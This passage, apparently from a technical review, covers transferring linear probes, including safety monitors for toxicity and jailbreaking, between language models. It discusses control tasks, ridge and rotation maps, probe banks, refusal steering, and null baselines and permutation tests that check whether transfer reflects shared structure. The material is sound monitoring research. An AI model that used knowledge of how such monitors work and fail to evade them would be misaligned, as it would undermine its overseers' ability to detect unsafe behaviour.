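Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise the agreement between directions, which requires labelled examples from every model, including the held-out one. The cosine of 0.79 is probably higher as a result. The choice had little effect on detection, since using the layer five-eighths of the way through every model worked about as well.

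To test steering, Kim and Han added the transferred refusal direction to Mistral's activations. Changing its strength from −5 to +5 raised the share of replies that Llama Guard judged safe from 54% to 100% on XSTest. Mistral's own direction raised it from 39% to 94%, and a random direction from 86% to 88%. They call this share the refusal rate, although it includes harmless replies that are not refusals. For sentiment, however, the transferred direction produced less than half the change that Mistral's own direction did.

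Gemma's poor results may arise because a few high-variance coordinates dominate its cosines, which Kim and Han's method has no step to correct. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps can correct for this, and they worked well when transferring into Gemma-3-12B. That comparison is only suggestive, because Gemma-3-12B is a newer model and they tested different properties. Fitting a ridge map to Gemma-2-9B and transferring the same ten directions would show whether Gemma lacks the shared structure or has it with some coordinates scaled differently.

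## Controlling what the probe and the map can learn by themselves

A fitted map can correct distortions that distances to anchors cannot, but the more a probe or a map can learn from its own training data, the less its success shows about the networks. A large classifier can learn almost any property from activations that identify the input, and a map trained on the right labels can make an unrelated probe work.

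### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined

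selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both tag 95% of words correctly, but one reaches 65% on the control task and the other 90%. Their selectivities are 30 and 5 percentage points. The second probe could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words, so its 95% is weaker evidence about the network.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and small neural networks predicted parts of speech about equally well, but the linear probes were far more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were substantially more selective.

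A control task only works if the items given random labels appear in both the training and test data. If every sentence had its own random label, no probe could predict the test labels better than chance. In a control task for truthfulness, a researcher could give each question a random label that all its answers share, then train the probe on some of each question's answers and test it on the rest.

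In a cross-model test, the researcher can also transfer the control probe. If the control probe works as well on the target model as the truthfulness probe does, the transfer shows that both models encode which text they are processing, but provides little evidence about truthfulness in particular.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that probe accuracy can be similar for trained and random networks, and for real and random labels. They instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels take few bits to transmit when the property is easy to read from the activations.

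One version, the *online code*, splits the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block's labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next block, retraining after each one. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels, and yᵢ₊₁ and hᵢ₊₁ are the labels and activations of the next block.

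For example, take 800 balanced binary labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If a probe on one network encodes the later blocks at an average of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, they take 30 + 40 + 40 bits, for a total of 210. On another network, the averages might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for a total of 350 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the probe on the second network needed more examples. Measuring accuracy only after training on all the labels would miss this difference.

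The measure is suited to comparing probes trained separately on each of two models. A transferred probe is not trained on the target's labels, so its advantage is that it can already predict the first block.

### Probe families that do not depend on the coordinates

A probe family should be stable, meaning that if it contains a probe f, it also contains the probe h → f(g(h)) for every invertible affine map g. Otherwise, a change of coordinates could turn an allowed probe into a forbidden one, and a property might seem readable in one model but unreadable in another that holds the same information. Affine maps are the relevant changes of coordinates because of the linear-head theorem.

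Lee and Kondor study this requirement for families that consist of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of continuous functions. They prove that the only stable families of this kind, apart from the one containing just the zero function, are the polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with an offset, and degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates.

In one dimension, for example, rescaling the input turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite set of functions can generate them all. The function x² avoids this problem because (ax + b)² is still a polynomial of degree 2. But a stable family that contains x² must also contain the lower degrees, because (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1. In several dimensions, a rotation turns a square into a sum that includes products, so a stable family that contains the squares must also contain the products.

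The theorem does not rule out neural-network probes. A network of fixed size can absorb an affine map into its first layer, so the class of such networks is stable under affine maps, but it is not a linear space. But training these probes can depend heavily on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor retrained several kinds of probe on Pythia-70m activations after each of 20 random affine changes. The linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.969 across the changes, with a standard deviation of 0.0008, while a small neural network's averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.188.

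Some properties do need a quadratic probe. A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, so neither word's number predicts agreement by itself. Lee and Kondor applied 30 linear probes for grammatical properties to each word and trained a second classifier on the resulting 60 scores. On Pythia-410m, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.755 and a full quadratic one reached 0.872. A restricted quadratic, which adds one product of two linear scores to a linear probe, reached 0.955.

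The full quadratic had 1,830 features for 4,000 training pairs and scored 1.000 on its training data, so stability does not prevent overfitting. Overfitting would be much worse on raw activations, where a quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients. The restricted form avoids most of these coefficients and remains restricted after any affine change of coordinates. Limiting the number of nonzero coefficients does not have this advantage, because such a change usually makes a sparse polynomial dense.

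### Setting the penalty

Even a linear probe has thousands of weights, so its penalty matters too. Sadeghi and Becker study a family of probes that makes the effect easy to see:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and λ is the penalty. Along a direction with variance e, the formula divides the mean difference by e + λ. A small λ gives a probe close to the Fisher discriminant, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means.

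When there are fewer examples than coordinates, shrinking λ towards zero leads to extreme overfitting. The direction approaches the part of Δμ along which the training examples within each class do not vary. All training examples in a class then get the same score, but this is no evidence of how new examples will score.

As with any penalty on weights, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. In the earlier example with Δμ = (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 9, λ = 5 gives weights proportional to (1, 0.43). If all activations were 100 times as large, the variances would be 10,000 and 90,000, and λ = 5 would give weights proportional to (1, 0.11), about the same as with no penalty.

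Sadeghi and Becker therefore express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the example, τ is 5 for the small activations and 50,000 for the large ones, and λ = τ gives (1, 0.43) in both cases. If λ were 1 in every model, a researcher would be comparing roughly a mean difference in Llama with a nearly unpenalised probe in Gemma.

The best λ was between about 0.3τ and 3τ for all three models and both main properties, and gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean-difference end of the family, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89.

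The researcher should choose λ on the source model's validation data or fix it in advance. Choosing λ by the transferred probe's AUROC on the target requires target labels, and it also inflates the result if those are the test labels. Sadeghi and Becker's retained shares have a milder form of this problem. For each pair, they found the multiple of τ that worked best for the target's own probe and used it for the source probe too. This requires labels that a new model would not have, but it probably did not favour transfer much, because they maximised the AUROC of the target's own probe rather than the transferred one. The best values were so close to τ that fixing λ = τ throughout would probably have given similar results.

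### Why a good fit on the training pairs says little

An affine map from the 1,536 activation coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B has about 3.5 million weights, plus offsets. Each output coordinate has its own 1,536 weights and an offset, so unpenalised least squares can generally fit up to 1,537 pairs of activations exactly, even if the two models' activations are unrelated.

Adding pairs reduces this effect only gradually. If the outputs are noise unrelated to the inputs, a regression with p inputs and n pairs explains on average p/(n − 1) of their variance in the training data. With 1,536 inputs, that is 77% for 2,000 pairs and 15% for 10,000. On new pairs, the same map would do worse than always predicting the average output.

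A map that fits its training data perfectly can still be useful. In the retrieval test by Gabriel and colleagues, least-squares maps with up to 4.2 million weights were fitted on 128 texts and still matched most held-out texts at the final layer. By comparison, the rotations of 100 principal components had 4,950 free parameters.

Only a test on held-out pairs can distinguish useful maps from useless ones, and every step has to be fitted without the test data. Gabriel and colleagues at first computed the principal components on all texts, including the test texts. This inflated retrieval accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019, even though computing the components uses neither labels nor pairs.

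### Transferring a probe means predicting its scores

For a single probe, the number of weights in the map matters less than it seems, because transferring the probe through a ridge map gives exactly the same result as using ridge regression to predict the source probe's scores directly from the target's activations.

As before, aᵢ and bᵢ are the centred activations of the source and target on text i, and the ridge map is M = C(S + αI)⁻¹, with C = Σ aᵢbᵢᵀ and S = Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ. By the transport rule, the source probe w becomes

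Mᵀw = (S + αI)⁻¹Cᵀw = (S + αI)⁻¹ Σ bᵢ(aᵢ·w)

The number aᵢ·w is the source probe's centred score on text i. Call it sᵢ. Now forget the map and look for target weights v that predict these scores:

minimise Σ (sᵢ − v·bᵢ)² + α‖v‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (S + αI)v = Σ sᵢbᵢ, and therefore

v = (S + αI)⁻¹ Σ sᵢbᵢ = Mᵀw

The offsets also agree, because both methods make the average predicted score equal the source probe's average score. The result holds for any source probe, as long as the map uses the same penalty α for all its outputs.

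In effect, the source probe labels the alignment texts with its scores, and the target learns to reproduce them. Successful transfer therefore shows that the target's activations linearly predict those scores, and that the prediction still works on the labelled test texts. It does not show that the two models arrange their activations the same way.

The equivalence also shows how much data a probe needs. The regression has one weight per target coordinate, so the number of alignment texts should be large compared with the target's width, but it need not be large compared with the millions of weights in the full map.

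### Neutral texts, task texts and task labels

The target can learn to predict a score only from texts where the score varies. Lee and Kondor showed this by transferring probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B with maps fitted on different texts. The table gives the AUROC.

| Texts used to fit the map | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| User messages from ToxicChat | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
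| All texts combined | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

The first two sets each had about 5,000 texts, so most of the difference must come from their content. Film reviews vary in sentiment but contain few attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. The toxicity and jailbreaking scores on these reviews would mostly reflect irrelevant differences, and the target would learn to predict those.

Fitting the map on texts from the task solves this problem but creates another. A probe with thousands of weights nearly reproduces the labels of its own training texts. If the map is fitted on those same texts, the transferred probe is in effect trained on a close copy of the labels, even though nobody labelled any data for the target model. For properties of the text itself, such as toxicity, the result may differ little from a probe trained directly on the target model.

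Lee and Kondor's main experiments fall into this category because they fitted their maps on the training texts of all their tasks. They report that the transferred toxicity probe reached 0.952 on Qwen2.5-3B without target labels, compared with 0.896 for a probe trained on 500 labels from that model. This is useful to a developer, but the higher score is unsurprising if the map passed on what the source probe had learned from about 5,000 labels. It is weaker evidence of shared structure than transfer through a map fitted on neutral text, like Sadeghi and Becker's. A compromise is to fit the map on unlabelled texts that are similar to the task's but that the source probe never saw in training.

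Training the map on the task's labels makes the test of a single linear probe meaningless. For any source probe w and any desired target probe v, the map

M = wvᵀ/‖w‖²

gives Mᵀw = v. A map trained to make w succeed can therefore turn it into the target's own probe, even if w consists of random numbers. Allowing only rotations does not help, because a rotation can turn w to point in any direction. With labels, even a rotation can find the target's best direction without any contribution from the source.

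### Direct matching and task loss

Most of the evidence on training maps with labels comes from stitched image classifiers like Lenc and Vedaldi's. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to fit the connecting map. *Direct matching* makes the mapped activations resemble the second network's, as the ridge and Procrustes maps do. *Task loss matching* adjusts the map until the joined network produces the right outputs.

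The experiments compared the methods on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. Task loss matching almost fully preserved the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, while direct matching did much worse and failed at several layers. Direct matching therefore appears to miss compatibility that task loss matching can find.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that task loss matching overstates similarity. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, then used the joined networks to judge which layers were most similar. A sensible measure should find that each layer is most similar to itself within a network, and to the layer in the same position in another copy. The table shows how often each method did so.

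| Method | Same network (ResNet, transformer) | Different copies (ResNet, transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8%, 24.2% | 35.3%, 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by the joined network's accuracy | 100%, 100% | 66.4%, 11.9% |
| Direct matching, judged by the distance between activations | 100%, 100% | 92.5%, 25.2% |

Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNet and 8.3% for the transformer. Task loss matching often gave a different layer a higher similarity score than the layer itself, even though training started from a directly matched map.

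To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the activations produced by task loss matching from the layer's normal activations, even though the joined networks still classified images well. The map had evidently learned to produce artificial inputs that made the later layers give the right answer. Directly matched maps that worked well produced activations that looked normal.

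These results do not cover language models, and no method reliably identified corresponding layers between the transformers. Balogh and Jelasity also see a legitimate use for task loss matching, because if the joined network fails even with a map trained on the labels, that is good evidence that the representations are incompatible. For linear probes, training a separate probe on the target provides the same negative evidence more simply.

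### What rank limits and rotations add

Restrictions on the map can make success more informative. Csiszárik and colleagues give a formula for the best unpenalised map of rank k. Fit the full map M first, then project its outputs onto the k directions in which they vary most. If P_k is that projection, the restricted map is P_kM, and the transferred probe is

(P_kM)ᵀw = Mᵀ(P_kw)

The rank limit therefore discards the part of the probe that lies outside the k directions and transfers the rest as before. If a rank-10 map works, the property lies mostly within ten high-variance directions that are predictable from the target. If the map fails, the property may have too little variance to be among the ten. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise found that the variance along a direction in image classifiers did not correspond directly to how much useful information it carried.

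When one rotation fitted without labels transfers several probes well, it is better evidence of matching geometry than a ridge map with the same AUROCs. The rotation, found by Procrustes, depends on how all the coordinates of the two models vary together, so the source probe's scores alone don't determine the transferred probe. Between models of equal width, the rotation must also preserve the angle between any two probes. If the source's truthfulness and sentiment probes are 60° apart, they will still be 60° apart in the target. A ridge map has no such constraint and in effect fits each probe separately.

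By this standard, Sadeghi and Becker's finding that Procrustes did about as well as ridge in ten of twelve cases is stronger evidence than their ridge results. Lee and Kondor found a larger gap between the two methods. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B, rotations averaged an AUROC of 0.744 over five properties, while ridge maps fitted on the same 76,000 rows of text averaged 0.864. This may be because Lee and Kondor centred the activations but did not standardise them, which could have let a few large coordinates determine the rotation.

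### The probe-visible quotient

Lee and Kondor restrict the map in another way, by aligning only what a chosen set of probes can detect. They call this set a *bank*. Two activations that get the same score from every probe in the bank count as the same point, and the space of these points is the *probe-visible quotient*.

For example, a bank might contain the probes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Neither uses the third coordinate, so (5, 2, 9) and (5, 2, −3) are the same point in the quotient, which has two dimensions. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' banks can produce exactly the same set of scores on all inputs, an invertible linear map takes one quotient to the other, even if the rest of the models' activations differ.

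To construct the quotient, they stack the bank's weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W and take its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors whose singular values exceed a thousandth of the largest become the rows of a matrix Q. The quotient coordinates of an activation h are Qh. A ridge map then predicts the source's quotient coordinates from the target's activations.

The *in-span fraction* measures how much of a new probe w lies within the bank's reach:

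in-span fraction = ‖Qw‖²/‖w‖²

The in-span fraction is 1 for the bank's own probes and 0 for a probe perpendicular to all of them. With the bank above, it is 0.36 for the probe (0, 0.6, 0.8).

The algebra of ridge regression shows what the quotient changes. Predicting Qh instead of h gives the map QM, so the transferred probe is

(QM)ᵀQw = Mᵀ(QᵀQw)

QᵀQ projects w onto the span of the bank. A probe in the bank is already in that span, so it transfers as it would through the full map. Any other probe loses any component outside that span before the map is applied. The quotient therefore cannot improve transfer for the bank's own probes unless the threshold removes a direction.

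Lee and Kondor built two synthetic models, with 64 and 128 coordinates, that encoded the same eight hidden variables. Each model also had up to 56 dimensions of unrelated variation. A bank of five probes covered five of the eight shared dimensions. With the most unrelated variation, a new concept within the bank's span transferred with a balanced accuracy of 0.991. A concept outside the span scored 0.519 through the quotient and 0.989 through the full map.

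They then rotated a concept gradually out of the bank's span. Accuracy through the quotient was 0.915 at 15°, 0.827 at 30°, 0.749 at 45° and 0.668 at 60°. The projection alone would produce almost exactly these values. For evenly spread Gaussian variables, two linear classifiers at an angle θ agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180° of cases, which gives 0.917, 0.833, 0.750 and 0.667.

The loss therefore happens in the source model, before the target is involved. The full map scored 0.989 on the uncovered concept, so the target did encode it. A low score through the quotient means that the bank does not cover a concept, and is not evidence that the target lacks it.

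In the experiment mentioned at the start, Lee and Kondor used a bank of 11 probes to transfer five monitors from Qwen to Mistral-7B. The control network had Qwen's architecture and random weights. The table shows the AUROC for each monitor.

| Monitor | Qwen2.5-7B (source) | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
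| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The random network went through the same fitting procedure, so its low scores show that the map alone could not produce the result. The control is less reassuring for harmful content, where the random network achieved almost half of Mistral's advantage over chance. Probes trained on 500 labelled examples from Mistral scored 0.912 for toxicity and 0.975 for sentiment, about the same as the transferred probes.

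The bank can also influence a model's behaviour. For each of 461 prompts, Lee and Kondor had Mistral write eight replies and used the transferred probes to select the one with the lowest risk score. This reduced Mistral's compliance with harmful requests from 74% to 58% and increased its refusals of harmless ones from none to 5%. The full map produced the same reduction in harmful compliance, as expected for probes within the bank.

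In another comparison, toxicity transferred to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.764 using a bank of 16 probes and 0.924 using the bank of 11. Lee and Kondor attribute this gap mainly to overlap among the larger bank's probes. But none of that bank's directions fell below the threshold, so by the algebra above, overlap should not affect a probe in the bank. A more likely cause is the difference in centring, since one bank used a separate mean for each dataset and the other used a single mean for all of them.

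**Properties outside the bank.** Lee and Kondor also built a bank from eight probes and transferred three that were not in it. The table gives the AUROC on Mistral.

| Property | In-span fraction | Through the quotient | Through the full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Harmful content overall | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

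For toxicity and sentiment, which were in the bank, the two methods gave identical scores. Lee and Kondor regard the full map's success on the other properties as a problem, because nothing warns the user that the bank did not cover them. They call such cases silent failures, although these probes did work on the target. The warning is better understood as being about validation. If a developer has checked the transfer only for the bank's properties, those checks provide little evidence about a probe that points in a different direction.

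The in-span fraction is also an imprecise predictor of transfer. When Lee and Kondor removed the jailbreaking probe from the bank of 11, only 17% of it lay within the span of the others. It still scored 0.922 on Mistral through the reduced quotient, compared with 0.669 through the full map, so the discarded part of the probe had apparently made the transfer worse. Across 18 properties, the in-span fraction correlated with the transferred AUROC at 0.74 to 0.80. But 11 of the 18 were in the bank and had a fraction of 1 by construction, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between covered and uncovered properties.

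Lee and Kondor propose deploying a transferred probe only if its in-span fraction is at least 0.05. Among the probes that passed, using the quotient instead of the full map lowered the average AUROC by 0.011 to 0.027 with the bank of 11 and by 0.043 to 0.066 with a bank of five. The bank's own probes lose no AUROC, so the whole drop comes from the others. A developer can avoid this drop by using the in-span fraction only as a warning and transferring the complete probe through the full map.

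## Baselines, null tests and error bars

A good transfer score can have more than one cause, even with a restricted probe and a map fitted without labels. A transferred AUROC of 0.75 might come from a direction both models share, from telltale words both encode, or from trying many layers and keeping the best. Each comparison below tests one alternative to shared structure.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
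|---|---|
| Source probe on its own model | The probe never worked, so there was nothing to transfer |
| Target's own probe | The target encodes the property weakly or not at all |
| Classifier that sees only the text | Both models pass on surface cues such as vocabulary |
| Untrained network of the same design | The architecture, the tokeniser and the fitted map produce the score without any learning |
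| Map fitted on shuffled pairs | The score does not depend on matching the two models' activations |
| Random direction | Almost any direction would separate the classes as well |
| Transfer in the reverse direction | The result comes from a peculiarity of one probe or one model |

### Reference scores

A weak source probe can make two representations look more different than they are. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), which compared languages instead of models, researchers trained a probe on each of 17 languages and tested it on the other 16. Accuracy was lower between languages with more different grammars (r = −0.66), as one would expect if similar languages share more structure. But probes for languages that differed more from the rest were also less accurate on their own language (r = −0.74), and four of the probes were at or below chance. Weak source probes may therefore explain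 part of the apparent failure to transfer.

Comparing transferred probes with the target model's own probe can reverse a ranking. On Toxic-chat, Bakker and Louizos report that transferred safety probes reached an AUROC of 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. The models' own probes reached 0.869 and 0.731, so the transferred probes retained 61% of the margin over chance (0.5) on Gemma and 73% on GPT-OSS. The Gemma score is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11, but the lower AUROC on GPT-OSS does not show that the probes transferred worse there.

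Testing transfer in both directions guards against generalising from the easier one. In the same study's experiment with three sizes of Llama, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.953 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 scored by that model's own probe. In the other direction, the larger model's probe scored 0.760 on the smaller model, compared with 0.873 for the smaller model's own probe.

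### What null controls score in practice

Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5, because reversing a direction's sign turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The useful baseline is how far they typically fall from 0.5. The researcher should sample them in the source model and put them through the same map and selection steps as the real probe.

Those steps can raise the random baseline considerably. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compared how well sets of coordinates agreed across models. On two principal components, the agreement was 0.958 for coordinates associated with the models' behaviour and 0.495 for random ones. The random score was high partly because the procedure kept the best of four values, and partly because the models share variation unrelated to the behaviour. The first canonical correlation barely distinguished the two kinds of coordinates, at 0.974 for those associated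 with behaviour and 0.817 for random ones.

Similarity measures also differ in the scores they give unrelated activations. Armenta (2026) measured these scores for three image classifiers in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*. The table compares debiased CKA with Bures similarity, another measure of how alike two sets of activations are.

| Activations compared | Debiased CKA | Bures similarity |
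|---|---|---|
| A network and a rescaled copy with identical outputs | 0.90–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Two different trained networks | 0.36–0.54 | 0.48–0.60 |
| A trained network and an untrained one of the same design | 0.01–0.06 | up to 0.38 |
| Shuffled inputs | below 0.001 | 0.26–0.29 |

Shuffled inputs give a Bures similarity above 0.25, so a score of 0.5 between two trained networks is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. The control values come from only 2,048 images and have no error bars.

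A score should also be compared with its ceiling, the highest value it could reach given the variation between repeated runs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) broke down each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. After shuffling the images to correct for chance, the researchers found scores from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of the ceiling. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the floor.

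Untrained language models are a less neutral control. They assign a different random vector to each token, so their activations still carry information about which words a text contains. This may be why the random network in Lee and Kondor's experiment reached 0.632 for harmful content. An untrained network therefore partly tests for surface cues, although a text-only classifier does so more directly.

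Shuffling the anchors does not always bring a transferred probe's AUROC down to 0.5. When Bakker and Louizos matched anchors at random, transferred probes averaged about 0.52 on BeaverTails and 0.58 on Toxic-chat. A likely reason is that unsafe replies are closer to all the anchors, or farther from all of them, than safe replies are. A probe whose weights don't sum to zero can use the average distance to the anchors, which doesn't depend on their order. A transferred AUROC of 0.58 on Toxic-chat is therefore no evidence that the models arrange examples alike.

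Controls can also help locate the cause of a failure. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested whether activations translated from one Pythia model could help another answer multi-step questions. Replacing the second model's activations with the translated ones lowered its score by 8.6 percentage points. Translations of shuffled inputs lowered it by 8.3 points, random vectors of the same length by 8.8 and zeros by 8.6, so the translated activations were no more useful than noise. Reinserting the model's own activations changed nothing, which makes a fault in the insertion procedure unlikely.

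### The text-only test

Two models that process the same text receive the same surface cues. If unsafe prompts in a dataset contain the word "bomb" and safe ones don't, a probe that detects the word will transfer between any two models that encode it. Tsatsos cites an earlier study of probes for malicious requests in which classifiers based on word counts did just as well.

His own test used the XSTest prompts, whose safe and unsafe versions share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). He turned each prompt into a list of word or character counts, giving less weight to those that occur in most prompts. He fitted a logistic regression to the counts, using the same eight train-test splits as for the probes.

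| Text-only classifier | Average AUROC | Range across splits |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.679 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 | 0.52–0.96 |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 | 0.57–0.87 |
| Prompt length | 0.508 | 0.21–0.83 |

The base models' probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. They beat the best text classifier in every split for all four models, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average.

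The advantage was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Both kinds of classifier were trained only on XSTest.

| Base model | Probe | Best text classifier | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.640 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.20 |

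The two 95% intervals for Llama overlap. Easier safe prompts would have hidden the problem, because every probe scored at least 0.944 when the safe prompts were ordinary instructions, such as requests for health tips.

Text-only classifiers transfer perfectly because their input does not change with the model. Replacing 0.5 with the text score in the retained share therefore shows how much of the probe's advantage over text transfers. On OR-Bench, the base Llama probe had a retained share of 77% on the chat version of Llama, but its share of the advantage over text was (0.693 − 0.640)/(0.752 − 0.640), or 47%. On XSTest, the two shares were 95% and 90%.

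This adjusted share is only a rough guide, because a probe and a text classifier with similar AUROCs may get different examples right. A more direct check is to add the transferred probe's score to the text classifier and see whether its predictions improve. A text classifier trained on character-sequence counts from 450 prompts is also a weak baseline, and a stronger one could reduce the probes' margin further.

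### Why similarity scores rise by chance

Researchers often use similarity scores to choose layers or support a transfer result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which these scores rise even when the models have nothing in common.

One is width. Suppose two models' activations are independent, and each model has d uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The true covariance between any coordinate of the first model and any coordinate of the second is zero. Measured on n inputs, however, it varies around zero with a variance of 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs of coordinates, so the squared covariances add up on average to

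d²/(n − 1)

Ordinary linear CKA divides this sum by a similar quantity computed within the models, which is about d + d²/n. Unrelated activations therefore score roughly

(d²/n)/(d + d²/n) = d/(n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. The effect is smaller in real models, whose coordinates are correlated, but it still grows with width and shrinks with the number of inputs. Measures that count shared nearest neighbours are almost unaffected by width. If each of n inputs has k neighbours, unrelated models share a fraction k/(n − 1) of them, or about 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

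Selecting the best pair of layers also inflates similarity scores, just as it inflates AUROCs. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so their maximum scores are higher. They also tend to be wider, which inflates the scores further.

### Repeating the selection inside each permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, which destroys the pairing but leaves each model's own activations unchanged. They apply the same shuffle to all of that model's layers, recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, just as in the real analysis. After K shuffles, the p-value is

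p = (1 + number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the observed one)/(K + 1)

In the following invented example, each model has two layers and there are four shuffles.

| | Layers 1, 1 | Layers 1, 2 | Layers 2, 1 | Layers 2, 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairing | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
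| Shuffle 3 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

A careless researcher would pick layers 1 and 2 and compare 0.44 with the shuffled scores in that column. None reaches 0.44, so p = 1/5, the lowest value possible with four shuffles. Comparing 0.44 with the maximum score from each shuffle gives p = 2/5, because the second shuffle's maximum is 0.47.

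The method also gives a calibrated score. Let τ be the critical value, which is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, when the observed and shuffled scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Then

calibrated score = max((observed − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

With α = 0.2, τ is the fourth of the five values. It is 0.39 in the careless version, which gives a calibrated score of 0.05/0.61 = 0.08. In the correct version, τ is 0.44 and the calibrated score is 0. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles and α = 0.05 in their simulations.

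They then reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same calibration and found that agreement extended beyond near neighbours. Models also increasingly agreed on which examples are linked in the shortest network connecting all the examples, but agreed much less on the distances involved.

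### A permutation test for probe transfer

A transferred AUROC measured on held-out examples does not rise with width in this way, because a direction unrelated to the labels scores 0.5 on average. But selection still inflates it, and chance scores can be widely scattered when activations vary mostly along a few directions. A permutation test for a probe transferred through a ridge map can run as follows:

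1. Compute the source probe's score on every alignment text, for each source layer under consideration.
2. Shuffle these scores among the texts, using the same shuffle for all layers.
3. Refit the map, and choose the layers, the penalty and the source model again by the original rules.
4. Apply the resulting probe to the target's test examples, with their true labels, and record the AUROC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and compute p as above.

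Shuffling the scores is enough because, as shown earlier, transferring a probe through a ridge map amounts to predicting its scores. The test also takes little compute, because only the scores sᵢ change between shuffles in the transferred weights, (S + αI)⁻¹ Σ sᵢbᵢ, where α is now the ridge penalty. The researcher can factorise S + αI once for each target layer and penalty, then reuse the factorisation for every shuffle. With a Procrustes map, the researcher has to refit the map each time the paired activations are shuffled.

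The shuffles must account for groups of related texts. Gröger and colleagues point out that their guarantee requires the samples to be exchangeable, and that clustered samples need restricted permutations. For example, if the alignment data contain many tokens from each sentence, the researcher should shuffle whole sentences. Shuffling single tokens would destroy similarities within each sentence that are unrelated to the pairing, making the spread of null scores too narrow.

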